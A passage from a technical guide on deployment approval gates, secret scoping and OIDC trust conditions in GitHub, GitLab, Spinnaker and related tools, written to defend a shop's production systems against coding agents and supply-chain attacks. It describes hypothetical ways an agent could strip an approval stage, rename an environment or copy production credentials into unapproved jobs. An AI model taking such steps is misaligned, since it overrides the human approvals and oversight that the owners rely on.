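| `environment` line deleted or renamed to an unprotected environment | Job stays manual | Job stays manual, but anyone who may merge can run it | Job needs no approval, and starts by itself unless it is also manual |

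A protected environment without approval rules controls who may deploy, but the pause before deployment is still set in the pipeline file. If an agent edits that file to remove the pause, only approval rules keep the job waiting.

The last row shows the limit of GitLab's argument. The agent can't change the rules, but it can still edit the line in the file that connects the job to them. As on GitHub, limiting the production credentials to the production environment reduces the harm this can do.

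A team can also protect the file by keeping it in a separate project with its own permissions, as GitLab suggests. The shop's developers and agents could then read the pipeline's instructions, but only members of the other project with the right permissions could change them. On the paid tiers, the shop could instead leave the file where it is and require a code owner to approve any edit. GitLab notes that the list of code owners also needs an owner, because otherwise somebody could remove the requirement by editing the list. This option is simpler, but it relies on the code owner noticing a one-line change in a merge request that may contain hundreds of others.

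### Protection at group level

A project's Maintainers can change a protected environment's approval rules or remove its protection. Unprotecting an environment deletes its access lists, so restoring the protection requires entering them again. Many companies give developers the Maintainer role for everyday tasks such as pushing to protected branches, and an agent that uses a Maintainer's login can change the same settings.

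With group-level protection, the Owners of a GitLab group can set deployment rules that the group's projects inherit and cannot edit. GitLab's *Group-level permissions config for Protected Environments* proposed this for organizations with thousands of projects, where checking each project's settings would be impractical. The proposal let the group's Maintainers change the rules. GitLab raised the requirement to Owner in version 15.3, according to an older copy of its *Protected environments*.

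A project can add its own rules, but whoever runs a deployment must satisfy both the project's rules and the group's. If the group allows only operations to deploy to production, Ruth cannot gain access by adding the service team to the project's list. Her job would fail with an error. The group's Owners can also require approvals, and the API accepts the same `approval_rules` format for groups as for projects.

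Group rules apply to a deployment tier, such as production or staging, instead of an environment's name. A single rule can therefore cover one project that calls its live system `gprd` and another that calls it `Production`. But GitLab tells teams to define the tier in `.gitlab-ci.yml`, so this protection also depends partly on a line that an agent can edit. If a new environment had the wrong tier, the group's production rule wouldn't cover it. The shop should also protect `production` by name in the project, and its reviewers should check changes to `deployment_tier` as carefully as changes to the `environment` line.

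## Manual judgment stages in Spinnaker and similar pipelines

Spinnaker's approval gate is a manual judgment, a stage that pauses the pipeline until a person chooses to continue or stop. A team can insert it between two other stages. GitHub and GitLab instead attach their approval rules to the environment. This difference affects who can remove the gate. An approval in Spinnaker can also change whose permissions the deployment uses.

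O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Structuring Deployments as Pipelines*, from a book that draws on Netflix's use of Spinnaker, describes a pipeline as a set of triggers, notifications and stages. Each stage does one kind of work, such as deploying an image or waiting for a person, and Netflix lets every team build its own pipeline from these parts.

### From a new image to production

Suppose the online shop moves its deployments to Spinnaker. A build job elsewhere still uploads each new image to the registry, and the upload triggers this pipeline:

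| Stage | When it starts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy to staging | A new image appears in the registry | Runs the image on trial servers |
| Manual Judgment | The staging deployment succeeds | Waits for a person |
| Deploy to production | The person chooses "continue" | Runs the image on the live servers |
| Roll back staging | The person chooses "rollback" | Restores the previous image on the trial servers |

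Spinnaker's tutorial *Safe Deployments* builds a similar pipeline. It makes the production stage wait by selecting the manual judgment stage in production's "Depends On" field. The judgment blocks only the stages that depend on it, directly or through another stage, while the rest of the pipeline continues.

A pipeline can therefore deploy to production before anyone approves. In the O'Reilly chapter's example, Spinnaker first deploys a canary, a small group of servers that runs the new version on a fraction of live traffic. The pipeline waits for the canary's measurements and a person's approval in parallel, and the full deployment needs both. The approver gets better evidence than a trial server could provide, but some customers are already using the new code. If an agent's change alters the database, the shop should also put a manual judgment stage before the canary.

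### What the approver sees and chooses

According to Spinnaker's *Pipeline Stages*, whoever sets up a judgment can write instructions on how to decide. The instructions can contain HTML, as OpsMx notes in its guide to the stage, so they could link to the change and its test results. The tutorial's instructions read "please approve this pipeline", which doesn't tell an approver what to check. For the checkout fix, the shop might ask Owen to place a test order on staging and compare the total.

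Spinnaker can email the approver when the stage starts waiting. The O'Reilly chapter also lists Slack, text messages and message queues as notification channels.

The person who sets up the stage can also offer a choice of inputs, such as "continue" and "rollback". The choice has no effect by itself. Each later stage needs a condition that tests it, and the tutorial gives the deployment stage this one:

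```text
${ #judgment("Manual Judgment").equals("continue") }
```

If someone adds the "rollback" option but leaves this condition off the production stage, an approver who selects "rollback" will release the change. The team should test all the options on a harmless pipeline before relying on them.

Spinnaker's stage reference gives no time limit for a judgment, so a team should find out what its own version does when nobody responds. The reference also doesn't mention restricting a judgment to named roles, although the feature appears to exist. *Example Policies* from Armory, which sells a commercial version of Spinnaker, includes a policy that blocks a judgment if several roles can approve it or if its approving role isn't on an agreed list.

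One click on Continue completes the stage. A team that wants two approvals needs two manual judgment stages, preferably with different roles so that one person can't complete both. The reference doesn't describe an equivalent of GitHub's option to prevent self-review.

Spinnaker's execution windows guard against 3 a.m. deployments better than GitHub's wait timer does. A team can set the hours or days in which a stage may run, and the tutorial recommends this to make sure someone is in the office to intervene. But the waiting stage also has a "Skip Execution Window" control, so the window doesn't replace an approval.

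### Whose permissions the stages use

Spinnaker holds the cloud credentials itself and checks a user's permissions before it uses them. It attaches those permissions to applications and accounts. An application groups the servers and pipelines of one service, while an account is a connection to a cloud provider or other system, such as the shop's production cloud. Administrators grant permissions to roles and not to individuals. WRITE doesn't include READ, so they normally grant both:

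| Role | Members | Shop application | Staging account | Production account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `agents` | The coding agent | READ | READ, WRITE | None |
| `developers` | Ruth | READ, WRITE | READ, WRITE | None |
| `releasers` | Owen, Ines | READ, WRITE | READ, WRITE | READ, WRITE |

The agent can start the pipeline even though it has only READ on the application. Running a pipeline requires a third permission, EXECUTE, which Spinnaker's *Authorization (RBAC)* says comes with READ by default. Spinnaker's *Authorization Architecture* explains that EXECUTE was added later, and the default ensures that somebody can still run the pipelines of applications that don't list it. An administrator can list the roles that should have EXECUTE, or have it come with WRITE instead of READ.

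A Spinnaker pipeline runs its stages as the user who started it, according to Armory's *Auth Propagation in Spinnaker Pipelines*, and a stage fails if that user can't write to the account it would change. However, if a team selects the "Propagate Authentication" checkbox on the judgment stage, every later stage runs with the identity and permissions of the person who approved.

Suppose the agent builds an image of its checkout fix and starts the pipeline manually. The staging stage runs as the agent and succeeds. The pipeline then pauses for the manual judgment, and Owen tests an order and clicks Continue. If the box is cleared, the production stage still runs as the agent and fails despite Owen's approval, because the agent has no access to the production account. If the box is selected, the stage runs as Owen, and Spinnaker uses his permissions to deploy the agent's image to the live servers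 without ever giving the agent a production login.

Pipelines that start automatically have no user to run as. For these, a team can choose a service account, a named set of roles that Spinnaker uses in place of a person's. The service account's permissions then matter as much as the checkbox. The table assumes that the stage doesn't restrict who may approve:

| Run starts as | Who clicks Continue | Box cleared | Box selected |
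|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Owen | Production stage fails | Deploys as Owen |
| The agent | Ruth, or the agent itself | Production stage fails | Production stage fails |
| Service account without production WRITE | Owen | Production stage fails | Deploys as Owen |
| Service account with production WRITE | Owen | Deploys as the service account | Deploys as Owen |
| Service account with production WRITE | Ruth | Deploys as the service account | Production stage fails |

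In the last row, Ruth can't write to production herself, but if the box is cleared, her click releases a deployment that can.

### Arguments for and against propagation

Propagation lets an account with few permissions prepare a release without being able to complete it. Armory recommends the option for this purpose, with the judgment stage just before the deployment. Until Owen approves, a run that the agent started has no permission to change production, and an accidental click by the agent or Ruth can't grant it.

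The alternative is to give production access to something the pipeline can always use. CloudBees' *Pipeline access control* describes the problem with this in a competing product, CloudBees CD. In its example, one user may deploy only to development and another only to production. The first starts a pipeline and the second approves its entry to production, but the pipeline continues under the first user's identity. It can deploy to production only because the project itself has access, which CloudBees warns "can open security vulnerabilities". CloudBees CD therefore has an option to continue with the approver's permissions. If somebody restarts a failed run, it uses that person's permissions instead of the earlier approver's.

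The main objection is that Owen approves one deployment, but every stage after the judgment runs with his permissions. Spinnaker also has stages that run containers and scripts or start other pipelines. If a later stage deletes old servers, it does so as Owen, even if the instructions he read were only about checkout totals. If Owen has an administrator role, the later stages pass every permission check.

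Spinnaker is stricter about service accounts. According to Spinnaker's *Service Accounts*, a user can assign one to a pipeline only if that user has every role the service account has, to prevent privilege escalation. With propagation, a run that began with few permissions gains more as soon as somebody clicks Continue. This is deliberate, but it makes the approver responsible for checking both the image and the remaining stages. The production change is also recorded under Owen's name, so an investigator has to look at the start of the run to find the agent.

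For pipelines that agents can start, propagation is still the better choice, because the alternative is to give production permissions to the agent or to a service account in advance. The shop can limit the risk by putting only the production deployment and any checks on it after the judgment. Its approvers should use accounts that can deploy the shop but can't administer Spinnaker.

### A gate that belongs to the pipeline

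Anyone with permission to edit a Spinnaker pipeline can remove its manual judgment. An agent might do this while trying to speed up releases, just as it might remove GitLab's `when: manual` line. If it has Ruth's login, which has WRITE on the application, it can delete the stage or make production depend directly on staging, and either edit takes effect when it saves the pipeline. The production account has no record that it ever required an approval.

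Someone could also create a second pipeline that deploys to the same account without a manual judgment stage. A developer might do this for an urgent fix and forget about it, and an agent looking for a working example could then copy that pipeline. On GitHub, by contrast, a new workflow that names the production environment is subject to the same reviewer rule as the old one.

According to the O'Reilly chapter, Netflix keeps its pipelines under version control and records every execution. A team that does this can find and restore a deleted judgment stage, but probably only after a deployment has gone through without it.

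At the deployment target, Spinnaker protects write permission to the account. If the agent deletes the judgment and starts the pipeline with Ruth's login, the production stage fails because Ruth has no production access. But if the pipeline starts automatically with a service account that can write to production, the deployment succeeds without any approval. The judgment is therefore much stronger if only the approver can supply production permissions.

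### Permissions that protect the stage

A new Spinnaker installation doesn't enforce permissions until an administrator turns on authorization. Even then, Spinnaker treats any application or account without listed permissions as unrestricted. If nobody lists roles for the production account, anyone who can log in to Spinnaker can deploy to it. An administrator should therefore start with the accounts and give WRITE permission on production only to the people who approve releases.

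These people can also deploy without a pipeline. The Safe Deployments tutorial shows a user creating and replacing server groups directly from the application's clusters screen. An agent that uses Owen's login could do the same without a manual judgment, so agents should have separate accounts. Removing a role from an agent may not take effect immediately, because Spinnaker refreshes users' roles every ten minutes by default, although an administrator can start a refresh by hand.

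Spinnaker's *Pipeline Permissions* describes how to attach roles to an individual pipeline so that only people who have all of those roles can edit it. The feature is off by default. Attaching `releasers` would stop Ruth and the agent from deleting the judgment. But Spinnaker also creates a service account with the attached roles and uses it for automatic runs, so every new image would start a run that already had permission to write to production.

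The shop could avoid this by creating a separate role, `release-editors`, for Owen and Ines, with permission to run the application's pipelines and write to staging but not to production. Attaching that role would keep Ruth and the agent from editing the pipeline, while automatic runs would still need Owen's or Ines's permissions to get past staging.

Teams that move from manually created service accounts to this feature should check the resulting roles. If a pipeline has several triggers with different service accounts, Spinnaker's migration tool combines all their roles in one new account. A trigger that could previously deploy only to staging might then be able to deploy to production.

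Armory sells a policy plugin that can enforce manual judgment from outside the pipeline. One sample policy blocks users from saving a pipeline that has no manual judgment stage, but the stage can be anywhere in the pipeline, even after the deployment. A stricter sample requires approvals from a quality-assurance role and a security role before any deployment to a production account.

The plugin can also check a pipeline as it runs. Armory's sample policy for this is meant to block a deployment unless a particular approval stage has allowed it. However, the rule only checks stages that are in the pipeline, so if there are no approval stages of that kind, the deployment proceeds. A second rule that blocks deployments when there are none would fix this. Policies for a judgment stage need the same rule, because they are supposed to catch the stage's deletion, among other failures.

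### Jenkins, AWS CodePipeline and Azure DevOps

Jenkins, a build and automation server, and AWS CodePipeline also put the gate in the pipeline. In Jenkins, a developer adds an `input` step to the pipeline's code and can list who may respond, though Jenkins administrators can respond even if they are not listed. In CodePipeline, a team adds an approval action to a stage, as AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage* explains, and AWS permissions determine who may respond. The action fails if nobody responds within seven days. In both products, permission to approve is separate from permission to edit the pipeline, and anyone who can edit the pipeline can remove the gate.

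Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for building and releasing software, attaches approval checks to the resources a pipeline uses. Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks* explains that the owner of a resource defines its checks outside the pipeline file, so people who edit the file can't change them. A resource can be an environment or a service connection, which is the stored link that a pipeline uses to reach a cloud provider. A check on a service connection holds every stage that uses it, in any pipeline. If an agent renames the environment in the pipeline file, the stage still has to wait before it can use the production connection. The resource's administrators can disable or bypass the checks, as repository administrators can on GitHub.

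GitHub's environments and GitLab's protected environments are also target-owned gates, while GitLab's manual jobs belong with Spinnaker's judgments.

### GitHub, GitLab and Spinnaker compared

The table covers GitHub's required reviewers, GitLab's approval rules and Spinnaker's manual judgments.

| | GitHub | GitLab | Spinnaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule is stored | The environment's settings in the repository | The protected environment's settings in the project or group | A stage in the pipeline definition |
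| Who can change it | Repository administrators | Maintainers for a project's rules, Owners for a group's | Anyone with WRITE on the application, unless pipeline permissions or a policy restrict editing |
| How many approvals it takes | One, from any listed user or team member | The number set in each approval rule | One for each judgment stage |
| What happens on timeout | The job fails after 30 days | No approval time limit documented; the deployment stays blocked | No time limit in the stage reference; test the installed version |

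## Which secrets an unapproved run can reach

A deployment gate on GitHub withholds an environment's secrets from a job until the environment's rules pass. The gate doesn't cover repository secrets, organization secrets (which several repositories can share), the automatic job token, or anything that an earlier job left on a shared runner. A job that doesn't name the environment runs without approval, so the gate protects production only if that job can't get an equivalent credential from one of these sources.

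### Five credentials, stored in two ways

Suppose the shop requires a reviewer for production but set up its secrets before it knew about environments. All its stored credentials are repository secrets, and the cloud provider lets any job in the repository assume the production role. The table shows what each job could obtain if its workflow file were written to request it. A coding agent can edit that file on its own branch, and the test run then uses the edited version.

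| Credential | Test | Build | Deploy, before approval | Deploy, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-service key | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Package-registry token | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automatic job token | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Production database password | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Production cloud role | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The deploy job is the only job that has to wait for approval and the only one meant to have the production credentials. An agent trying to fix a failing test might copy the `DB_PASSWORD` line from the deploy job into the test job. The tests would then run against real customer records without anyone having approved a deployment.

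To fix this, the shop creates a new database password, stores it in the production environment and deletes the repository secret. It also configures the cloud provider to accept only jobs that name the production environment. The deletion is easy to forget because the deploy job still works if the repository secret remains. When an environment secret and a repository secret share a name, GitHub gives the job the environment secret.

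| Credential | Test | Build | Deploy, before approval | Deploy, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-service key | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Package-registry token | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automatic job token | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Production database password | No | No | No | Yes |
| Production cloud role | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the build job needs the registry token, but an edited test job could still use it to upload an image that nobody has reviewed. The shop could move the token to a second environment, `registry`, which only jobs on main can use and which has no reviewers. The build job would then get the token without waiting for approval, and a job on the agent's branch would fail if it named that environment.

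Pull requests from forks are less of a problem. Houwing (2026) explains in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that an ordinary `pull_request` workflow from a fork gets a read-only job token and no secrets. But a coding agent usually works on a branch of the shop's own repository, where that restriction doesn't apply.

Every job that starts gets a job token, whichever environment it names, so the team has to limit what the token can do. According to Houwing, the token could originally read and write almost everything in a repository. GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organizations and repositories. Workflows could also approve pull requests, and that approval could satisfy a required review. In 2022, GitHub added a setting to prevent this but still allowed it by default.

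An older repository may therefore still have both weaknesses. The shop should choose the read-only default and stop workflows from approving pull requests. A workflow file can still request more permissions than the default for its own jobs, so reviewers should look for changes to `permissions:` as well as to `environment`.

An attack in May 2026 relied on the same exposure at a much larger scale. The Hacker News' *Megalodon GitHub Attack Targets 5,561 Repos with Malicious CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes 5,718 malicious commits, pushed within six hours, that added workflows to send secrets, cloud credentials and OIDC tokens to an outside server. Such a workflow can immediately read any repository secret it references, but if it references an environment with required reviewers, it has to wait for approval.

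GitHub has since added a partial defense for public repositories. In July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would hold workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator with write access approves them in an authenticated web session. A thief who has only an access token can't give that approval. The defense doesn't hold malicious runs that GitHub fails to identify.

### Making the cloud provider check the environment

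The shop can't move its cloud role into an environment, because the role has no stored password. A job whose workflow file grants it `id-token: write` can request an OIDC token. The cloud provider then decides whether to accept the token by comparing its claims, which are statements about the job, with a trust condition the team has written.

The most important claim is the subject, `sub`. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that its last part depends on how the job started and whether it names an environment. For the shop, which created its repository in 2024, the subjects look like this:

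| Job | Subject |
|---|---|
| Test, in a pull request | `repo:shop-org/shop:pull_request` |
| Build, after a merge, with no environment | `repo:shop-org/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` |
| Deploy, naming production | `repo:shop-org/shop:environment:production` |

On AWS, a correct condition for the production role requires the third subject exactly:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
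    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:shop-org/shop:environment:production"
  }
}
```

The first line checks the audience, which is the service GitHub issued the token for. The second allows only jobs that reference the production environment. Such a job can't request a token until it starts, and it can't start until production's rules pass, so Owen's approval also controls access to the cloud role.

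This version is too broad:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
  },
  "StringLike": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:shop-org/shop:*"
  }
}
```

The asterisk matches all three subjects, including the one for a test job that runs an agent's unreviewed code. The deploy job still waits for Owen, but the other two could change the live servers without him. ActionScope, a tool that checks these policies, reports two wider mistakes, which are a wildcard that covers a whole organization and a policy with no subject condition. If the policy checks only the audience, workflows in other people's repositories may be able to use the role.

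A condition that names the main branch is also wrong. It admits the build job, which nobody approves, and refuses the deploy job, because GitHub puts the environment in the subject in place of the branch. A developer who sees the deployment fail might delete the `environment` line, which removes both the error and the approval gate. The right fix is to change the cloud condition and use the environment's branch rule to restrict deployments to main.

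For OIDC, the cloud provider checks only the environment's name, not its rules. If somebody deletes the environment, GitHub deletes stored secrets such as the database password with it, but the cloud provider's condition stays the same. A job in the empty replacement environment can therefore get a token with the right subject without anyone's approval. So can a job in a private repository on the Team plan, which can't require reviewers. A team that uses OIDC should check regularly that production still has its rules.

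A stricter condition can also require a particular workflow. GitHub lets administrators add to the subject the claim `job_workflow_ref`, which identifies a reusable workflow, one that other workflows can call. The shop could keep its deployment steps in a reusable workflow, in a repository that its agents can't change, and have the cloud provider accept only jobs that use it. However, the claims administrators choose replace the default subject, so selecting only the repository's owner, for example, removes the environment's name.

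Subjects also changed in 2026. They used to identify repositories only by name, so somebody who took over an abandoned name could produce the same subject as its former owner. GitHub (2026) responded by adding permanent ID numbers. In a repository created after July 15, 2026, the shop's subject would look like this:

```text
repo:shop-org@123456/shop@456789:environment:production
```

Older repositories keep the previous format until the owner opts in, but renaming or transferring one now switches it to the new format. If the shop renames its repository, the deploy job won't be able to use the production role until somebody updates the condition. Replacing the IDs with an asterisk would restore deployments but remove the protection.

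### Letting the registry hold the release

Package registries can also accept OIDC tokens, an arrangement called trusted publishing. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets a package's owner specify the workflow and, optionally, the environment that a publishing job must use. If the owner leaves the environment blank, a job can publish without passing the gate. GitHub, which owns npm, believes that removing long-lived credentials from pipelines is the most useful single step against supply-chain attacks.

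npm also offers an approval step of its own. With staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, a workflow uploads a new version, but npm doesn't release it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. For a library, where the upload is normally the release, this puts a person after the last automated job. The approval also takes place outside GitHub Actions, so an edit to a workflow file can't remove it.

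Teams that can't yet use trusted publishing can create a token that can stage versions but not release them. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that such a token can still deprecate versions and move the labels that determine which version npm installs by default. A thief couldn't use it to publish new malicious code, but could direct users to an old version with a known flaw.

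### What one job can leave for the next

GitHub's own runners use a fresh machine for each job, so an agent's test job leaves nothing on the machine that later runs the deployment. A self-hosted runner, which the team operates itself, may run one job after another on the same machine. GitHub warns that jobs on self-hosted runners aren't isolated in containers, even if they use environments, and advises teams to protect environment secrets there as carefully as repository secrets.

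Suppose the shop runs all its jobs on one server in the office. The agent's test starts a small web server program and fails to stop it. GitHub correctly withholds the password from the test job. When Owen approves the deploy job an hour later, GitHub sends the password to the same machine, where the program is still running under the same user account. The program could read the files that the deployment writes, including any that contain credentials.

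The team could use GitHub's runners, or ephemeral ones that it discards after a single job. If it needs its own server for production, that server should never run jobs from pull requests. The OIDC token also includes a claim that identifies the runner as GitHub-hosted or self-hosted, so a cloud provider that can read this claim could refuse self-hosted runners for a sensitive role.

Jobs can also affect each other through the Actions cache, where workflows store downloaded libraries and other files to save time. A job with few permissions could put an altered file in the cache, and a trusted job might later restore and run it. In December 2024, attackers got into Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, through a pull request whose branch name contained a command. According to Houwing, the project's own release workflow then built two malicious versions from a poisoned cache.

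The change announced in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) closed the most common of these paths. Workflows started by events that people without write access can trigger can now read the main branch's cache but not change it. GitHub later added a `cache-mode` setting that lets teams restrict cache access for individual jobs. The simplest precaution for the shop is to use no cache in the deploy job.

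### GitLab variables and Spinnaker accounts

GitLab projects normally store credentials in CI/CD variables. By default, a variable is available to every job in the project's pipelines. A Maintainer can mark it as protected, which limits it to pipelines on protected branches and tags, or give it an environment scope, which limits it to jobs that name a matching environment. The shop should do both for its database password.

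Neither restriction makes a job wait for a person's approval. If the password has the scope `production` but the environment isn't protected, an agent can add `environment: production` to a test job and receive the password, unless the variable is also protected. A protected environment's approval rules do make the job wait, and a blocked job has no variables because it hasn't started. The Free tier has no such rules, so if the password is limited to protected branches there, merge review is the last approval before a job can use it.

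In October 2026 GitLab made a more selective store, Secrets Manager, generally available on its paid tiers. According to GitLab (2026), a job must declare each secret it needs in the pipeline file and must also match the secret's scope. One rule can require both a protected branch and a production environment. GitLab recommends assuming that the agents in every job will use any credential they can reach, which is sensible for an agent that keeps trying things until a test passes. GitLab also records which pipeline and job read each secret, so a team would know which runs to investigate after a leak.

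Spinnaker holds the cloud credentials itself, so a deployment stage never receives the production key, and the code it deploys can't print the key in a log. But an automatic run with a powerful service account can still use the production account without anyone's approval.

Moving deployments to Spinnaker also does not remove the build job's credentials. Anyone with the registry token can start the shop's pipeline by uploading an image, and the first stage deploys that image to the staging servers before the manual judgment.

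### Pulumi: approving access to the credentials

Pulumi, a tool that creates and changes cloud resources from code, has no built-in approval step for deployments. Pulumi's *Requiring Approval Before a Deployment Runs* suggests requiring approval for the credentials instead. Pulumi stores them in what it also calls an environment, and an administrator can require one or more people to approve each request to open it.

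Suppose Ruth wants to deploy the checkout fix with Pulumi. She asks to open the production credentials for an hour and gives a reason. Owen approves, and one of them applies the request to activate her access. Ruth then starts the deployment, which uses her access to open the credentials. If she starts it without that access, it fails instead of waiting for Owen to approve.

Someone could bypass a gate that belongs to a pipeline by deleting the approval stage or copying the deployment to a second pipeline. Neither works here, because the deployment still needs the same credentials. However, Owen approves before the run exists, and his approval gives Ruth access for a period of time, regardless of what she deploys. An agent using her login could therefore start a different deployment during the same hour.

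The method fits automated deployments poorly. A deployment that starts from a code push runs under a temporary identity that can't hold an approval given in advance. Pulumi's workaround is a dedicated account whose access somebody approves before each run. A team that releases often might approve access for long periods, during which the account would have the standing access that the approval was supposed to prevent. It would be more practical for the shop to request short access for rare and risky work, such as replacing the database server.

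### Secrets for the agent, and secrets for its code

Copilot cloud agent can't read the shop's Actions secrets while it works. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* describes a separate store, called Agents secrets, for credentials the agent needs, such as a token for downloading private packages. Copilot receives them automatically as environment variables, which any script it runs can read. The exceptions are secrets whose names begin with `COPILOT_MCP_`, which go only to MCP servers, the programs that connect the agent to outside tools.

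Teams used to set up these credentials separately in each repository's `copilot` environment. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* explains that an organization can now share one secret among many repositories. This saves work but makes it easy to give a credential to more agent sessions than need it. No deployment gate covers the Agents store. If the shop put its database password there, Copilot would have it from the first command of every session. The store should therefore contain only credentials that the shop would let the agent use unsupervised.

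Code written by an agent can read Actions secrets even when the agent itself can't. Copilot may finish its session without seeing the test-service key, but the key is available when its new tests run. That run needs approval first, unless an administrator has used the March 2026 setting to waive approval for Copilot.

Whether it is reasonable to waive run approval depends on what the test job could obtain. If all secrets are stored at repository level, a workflow edited by an agent could use the production password without anyone approving the run. If the production and registry credentials are behind protected environments, the same workflow could reach only the job token and a key to a practice payment service. The token is the greater concern because the edited workflow could request write permission, though a protected main branch limits the damage. A team that gets a few agent pull requests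 a day should probably keep the approval, but a team that gets hundreds may find that people approve runs without reading the changes.

Run approval applies to Copilot, not to every agent. If an agent pushes with Ruth's login, GitHub treats the workflows it triggers as hers. GitHub's rules on who may start workflows have since become generally available. They can name Copilot or another app, but they can't distinguish Ruth from an agent that uses her account.

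GitHub also changed how workflows fetch code from pull requests. According to GitHub, a `pull_request_target` job that runs code from a stranger's fork exposes the repository's token and secrets, and the organization's secrets, to that code. In March 2026, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned that an autonomous campaign called hackerbot-claw was scanning public repositories for insecure workflows. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) describes the campaign as AI-powered and reports that it ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

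In June GitHub released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard step for fetching code. By default, it will not fetch a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` job. Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, reports that older versions got the same protection on July 20, except in workflows that specify an exact commit. Teams can opt out with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` input, which a reviewer should notice.

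The new default gives little protection against the shop's own agent. GitHub exempts pull requests from branches in the same repository, where the agent works. The default also doesn't cover commands that fetch the code directly with Git, or some other triggers. From December 2, 2026, GitHub will also block `pull_request_target` in public repositories unless a policy allows it. Private repositories will need their own policy.

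### Scoped secrets: still a plan

In March 2026 GitHub announced scoped secrets, which would tie a credential to particular branches, environments, workflow files or reusable workflows. According to GitHub, a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive them. This would fix the weakness shown in the first table, because the shop could let only its release workflow use the registry token, and an edited test job wouldn't receive it.

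GitHub also plans to separate writing code from managing secrets. Anyone with write access to a repository can now manage its Actions secrets too. A developer whose test keeps failing can therefore paste a production credential into a repository secret, which no approval gate protects, and an agent with the same login and access to the credential could do the same. Under the plan, managing secrets would require administrator access or a dedicated role.

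In March, GitHub aimed to release a public preview of scoped secrets within three to six months, or by the end of September. Its summary of the supply-chain protections it had released by July didn't include them. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) noted that the summary contained many changed defaults but nothing new. GitHub has released other parts of the March plan, including rules on who may start workflows and a way to lock the versions of actions, which entered public preview in October. Until it releases scoped secrets, teams have to use environments to limit which runs can reach a secret, including environments like `registry` that have no reviewers.

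### Two thefts, with and without a gate

GitHub's March plan cites attacks on tj-actions/changed-files, Nx and trivy-action as reasons for the new controls. A deployment gate would have helped much more in the Nx attack than in the tj-actions/changed-files attack.

The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a commit or pull request has changed. Houwing traces the March 2025 attack on it to another compromised action, which most likely exposed the access token of the tj-actions bot. The attackers pointed the version tags of changed-files at malicious code that copied credentials from the runner's memory into the workflow log, which anyone could read in public repositories. Teams that referred to the action by a tag ran the malicious code without changing anything themselves.

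If the shop had used the action in its test job, the attackers could have obtained the test-service key and the job token, but not the database password, because they could not add it to the test job's workflow file. If the shop had used the action in the deploy job, perhaps to decide which services needed a new version, the gate would have held the job until Owen approved it. He would have seen an ordinary change to the shop's code and no change to the workflow, and his approval would have released the password to the malicious code.

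A gate probably wouldn't have protected the bot's token either. Bots use such tokens for routine work, often many times a day, and few maintainers would approve each use. A job token that expires when the job ends would have been much less useful to a thief.

In August 2025, attackers exploited a `pull_request_target` workflow to run their own commands in the repository of Nx, a widely used build tool. They used the job token, which no environment rule withholds, to start the project's publishing workflow. They made that workflow send them the npm publishing token, then used it to publish malicious versions of Nx.

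If Nx had kept its npm token in an environment with required reviewers, the publishing job would have stopped before it received the token. A maintainer would then have seen a pending release that nobody on the team had started. Even a tired reviewer would have had a fair chance of rejecting it, although the gate would have failed if the request had looked like a normal release. Trusted publishing would have left no permanent token to steal, but a malicious job could still have published while it ran, so required review would still have been useful.

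An approval gate can't help after a permanent credential has leaked. Attackers uploaded two of the four malicious Ultralytics versions to PyPI, the Python package registry, using a token the project hadn't revoked. They didn't need a workflow, so GitHub had no job to hold. Datadog Security Labs reports that the attackers behind the malicious versions of Trivy, a security scanner, also used compromised credentials.

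### What an approval releases

When Owen approves the deploy job, he makes all of production's secrets available to it. On GitHub, he can't release the cloud role and hold back the database password. The workflow file determines which secrets the job receives, so if an agent's change adds another secret to the deploy job, he has to notice it before he approves.

The approval covers all the code in the job, which for the shop means the checkout action, `deploy.sh` and any program or library the script runs. The workflow passes `DB_PASSWORD` only to the last step, which reduces accidental exposure. But all the steps share a machine, and the tj-actions attack took credentials from the memory of machines like it. If the agent's checkout fix added a library that `deploy.sh` loads, that library can read the password just as the script can.

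The shop could release fewer secrets with each approval by splitting the deploy job in two, with one job and environment for the database change and another for the servers. Most of its changes don't touch the database, so for those Owen would approve only the server job. Neither job should run tests or download libraries, since the build job can do both without production credentials.

The shop should also pin every action in these jobs to an exact version. Its sample workflow uses `actions/checkout@v6`, a tag that the action's maintainers can move to a different commit. Using a full commit hash instead would prevent such a move from changing what the workflow runs. The locking feature that GitHub (2026) describes lets a team keep readable tags while running only the commits it has locked, but someone still has to check that those commits are safe.

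GitHub masks known secrets in the log, but code that can read a secret can get around this by printing it in another form, as GitHub's own researchers warned in 2021. In November 2026 GitHub (2026) began a public preview of a scanner that searches finished logs for credentials in the formats that service providers use. It may find a leaked cloud key, but probably not a database password that Ruth made up. GitHub is also testing a firewall that records where a workflow sends data but doesn't yet block anything.

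If an approved job turns out to have run malicious code, the team should replace every production secret the job received, even if the log shows no sign of a leak. It should also end any cloud sessions the job opened, since temporary access can outlast the job.

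## Who started the run and who approved it when an agent is involved

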